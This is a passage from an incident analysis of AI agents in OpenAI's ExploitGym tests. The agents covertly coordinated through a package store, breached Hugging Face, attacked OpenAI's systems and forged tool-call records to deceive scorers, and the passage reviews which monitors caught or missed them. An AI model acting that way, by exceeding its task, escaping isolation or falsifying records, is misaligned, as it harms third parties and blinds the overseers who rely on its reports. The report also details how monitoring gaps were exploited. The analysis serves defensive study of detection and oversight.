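| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | About 46 days |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | 14 days |
| July 5 | Monitoring reported that Artifactory was down | Responders found the intrusion, rebuilt Artifactory and revoked credentials | About 5 days |

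The June alert was a success for conventional detection. It came about a day after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, and the responders correctly found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a port sweep may have seemed less alarming in a test where agents are supposed to attack software.

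Uptime monitoring raised the July alert because the agents had sent so much traffic that Artifactory failed. The same kind of monitoring would have shown nothing in Microsoft's example of the poisoned web page. It would also have missed a few agents exchanging short notes, since that would not have caused an outage.

OpenAI's repairs removed the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, but the agents could still communicate through Artifactory. Incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the next afternoon.

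Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Signals that OpenAI had recorded

#### The contents of Artifactory

The part of Artifactory that OpenAI copied on July 20 contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the main message board. METR estimates from a sample that more than 90% of the others were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Comparing the entries with those from an ordinary week would probably have exposed the problem.

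The board also grew quickly, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages in the three hours after the first message, about two days before the breach. OpenAI didn't need a learned baseline to recognize this as abnormal. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so their interaction graph should have had no lines, and even one message was a violation.

#### The agents' reasoning

OpenAI also stored the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" Others acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then argued that the attack would help their peers.

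OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI describes no test of the claim. It also reports preliminary experiments in which another model reviewed the agents' tool calls and would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

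Neither result includes a false positive rate, which matters when monitoring tens of thousands of agents. The rate could be especially high in a cybersecurity test, where legitimate work includes writing attacks.

#### Unsolvable tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

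An unsolved task can help a company decide which runs to review first, though it isn't evidence of misconduct. The ExploitGym paper had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have used that warning and its own past results to select runs for closer monitoring.

#### Comparing agents with each other

A detector that looks for the agent least like its peers, such as BlindGuard, might have flagged the wrong agents. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. The unusual agents in this group were those that did not take part.

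The result could have been different if the detector had compared all the agents in the test, because the 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The assumption of an honest majority therefore held across the whole test but not among the agents that were communicating.

### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face could not read the agents' reasoning and had to rely on what they did to its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security telemetry. Several such signals together revealed the breach. This process resembles Google's two-stage review of agent sessions, but Hugging Face applied it to general security records.

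The July 16 disclosure gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13, or later. The IT company noze summarized a later Hugging Face report in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The summary lists the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. If Hugging Face did detect the breach on Monday, it did so roughly 43 to 58 hours after the first loss of data.

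According to the summary, several security tools had produced signals earlier in the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise the priority of the alerts or connect them as it should have. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected only after the agents had spent most of the weekend inside the network. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend staffing may therefore have contributed to the delay.

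The attack had already slowed by then because a large share of the agents had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. They included all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Without this interruption, the delay in detection could have allowed more damage.

Conventional network checks were also at a disadvantage because the agents passed commands and data through legitimate public websites. Such traffic, noze points out, doesn't trigger alarms based on a website's reputation.

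#### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

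The later reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage from its report quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The number therefore doesn't show how many suspicious events the company's own sensors reported during the attack.

Some of the recorded data was also encoded, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data. A detector that searches for readable passwords or keys would have missed the rest, even with a complete log.

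SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organization, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the cleanup because it could not tell code the agents had scattered during the test from real malware.

### How the companies connected their investigations

On July 16, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they recorded the attack. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.

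An alert about a separate attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems, led to the answer about the Hugging Face breach. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool at OpenAI reported unusual identity and permission requests made under Artifactory's accounts. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

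While investigating this activity on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These matches linked the two companies' records, much as a shared trace identifier would have.

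OpenAI recognized its agents' likely role about nine days after the first loss of data, and only because agents had also attacked its own systems. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server address to OpenAI without that alert. OpenAI's report doesn't include the date Hugging Face found the address.

### Gaps and forgeries in the transcripts

METR's transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Many were missing small parts, often because an agent's environment had been reset. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events across agents.

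METR found that agents had forged tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The transcript showed one command, but the agent had run another. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer. METR found only small tests of the method, and the preparations were still visible in the transcripts, but it warns that it could have missed more skillful forgeries.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but the reports don't make this clear. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to treat a transcript's record of a tool call as proof of what the agent ran. A record from outside the agent's environment could confirm what it ran.

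The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, which helped the investigators. METR isn't sure why, but suggests the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't read it. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might write it differently.

The investigation also revealed weaknesses in using models as reviewers. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which cost about $400,000 in API credits, an average of roughly $300 per transcript. The reviewing agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem,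 because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The forged approval in the SentinelAgent study exposed the same weakness, but here the approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's planned changes address both the missing signals and the slow response to existing ones. The company is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also adding sensors to individual computers, setting a common minimum for identity and network monitoring, and placing tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Automated tests will check whether these controls still work.

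The new rules for responding may matter more, given what happened in June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

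The new rule makes pausing the default when there is doubt, but it will be hard to maintain if false alerts interrupt tests every day. Even with the rule, staff could repeat the mistake of recognizing that agents are communicating but deciding that this is harmless. OpenAI is therefore writing criteria for which behavior requires escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents.

Despite these changes, OpenAI had another incident on September 20, less than four weeks after it published its plans.

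### Delays across incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which an outside group, which it calls GTG-1002, used the company's model as a tool. The agents were therefore doing what their users wanted. A model's provider has an advantage in detecting such a campaign because it can read the requests to the model and may be able to connect attacks on several victims. But it can't easily verify a user's claim to be an authorized security tester, and it receives no records if the attacker runs an open model elsewhere.

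The other cases concern agents that went beyond their tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program, on June 18. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April. The table compares the delays, with "unknown" where the date or signal has not been established.

| Event | Detected | Detector | Signal | Delay |
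|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | By November 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| First message board at OpenAI, May 12 | Around May 26 | OpenAI staff | Direct observation | About 2 weeks |
| Administrator access to Artifactory, June 26 | Alert June 27; intrusion recognized July 5 | OpenAI | Port sweep, then an outage | About 1 day to the alert, 9 days to recognition |
| Medicare portal access, June 18 | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 6 weeks |
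| Hugging Face breach, July 11 | Probably July 13 | Hugging Face | Combined security signals | Roughly 43–58 hours |
| Same breach, traced to its source | July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching credentials and server address | About 9 days |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, from July 9 | July 19 | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related requests | About 10 days |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic, from April | By July 30 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; up to about 4 months until disclosure |

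Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because incidents that nobody noticed are missing. The detection delays are probably biased toward short ones too. If an agent broke into a system in August 2026 and the owner takes six months to notice, the case won't appear in any list until February 2027.
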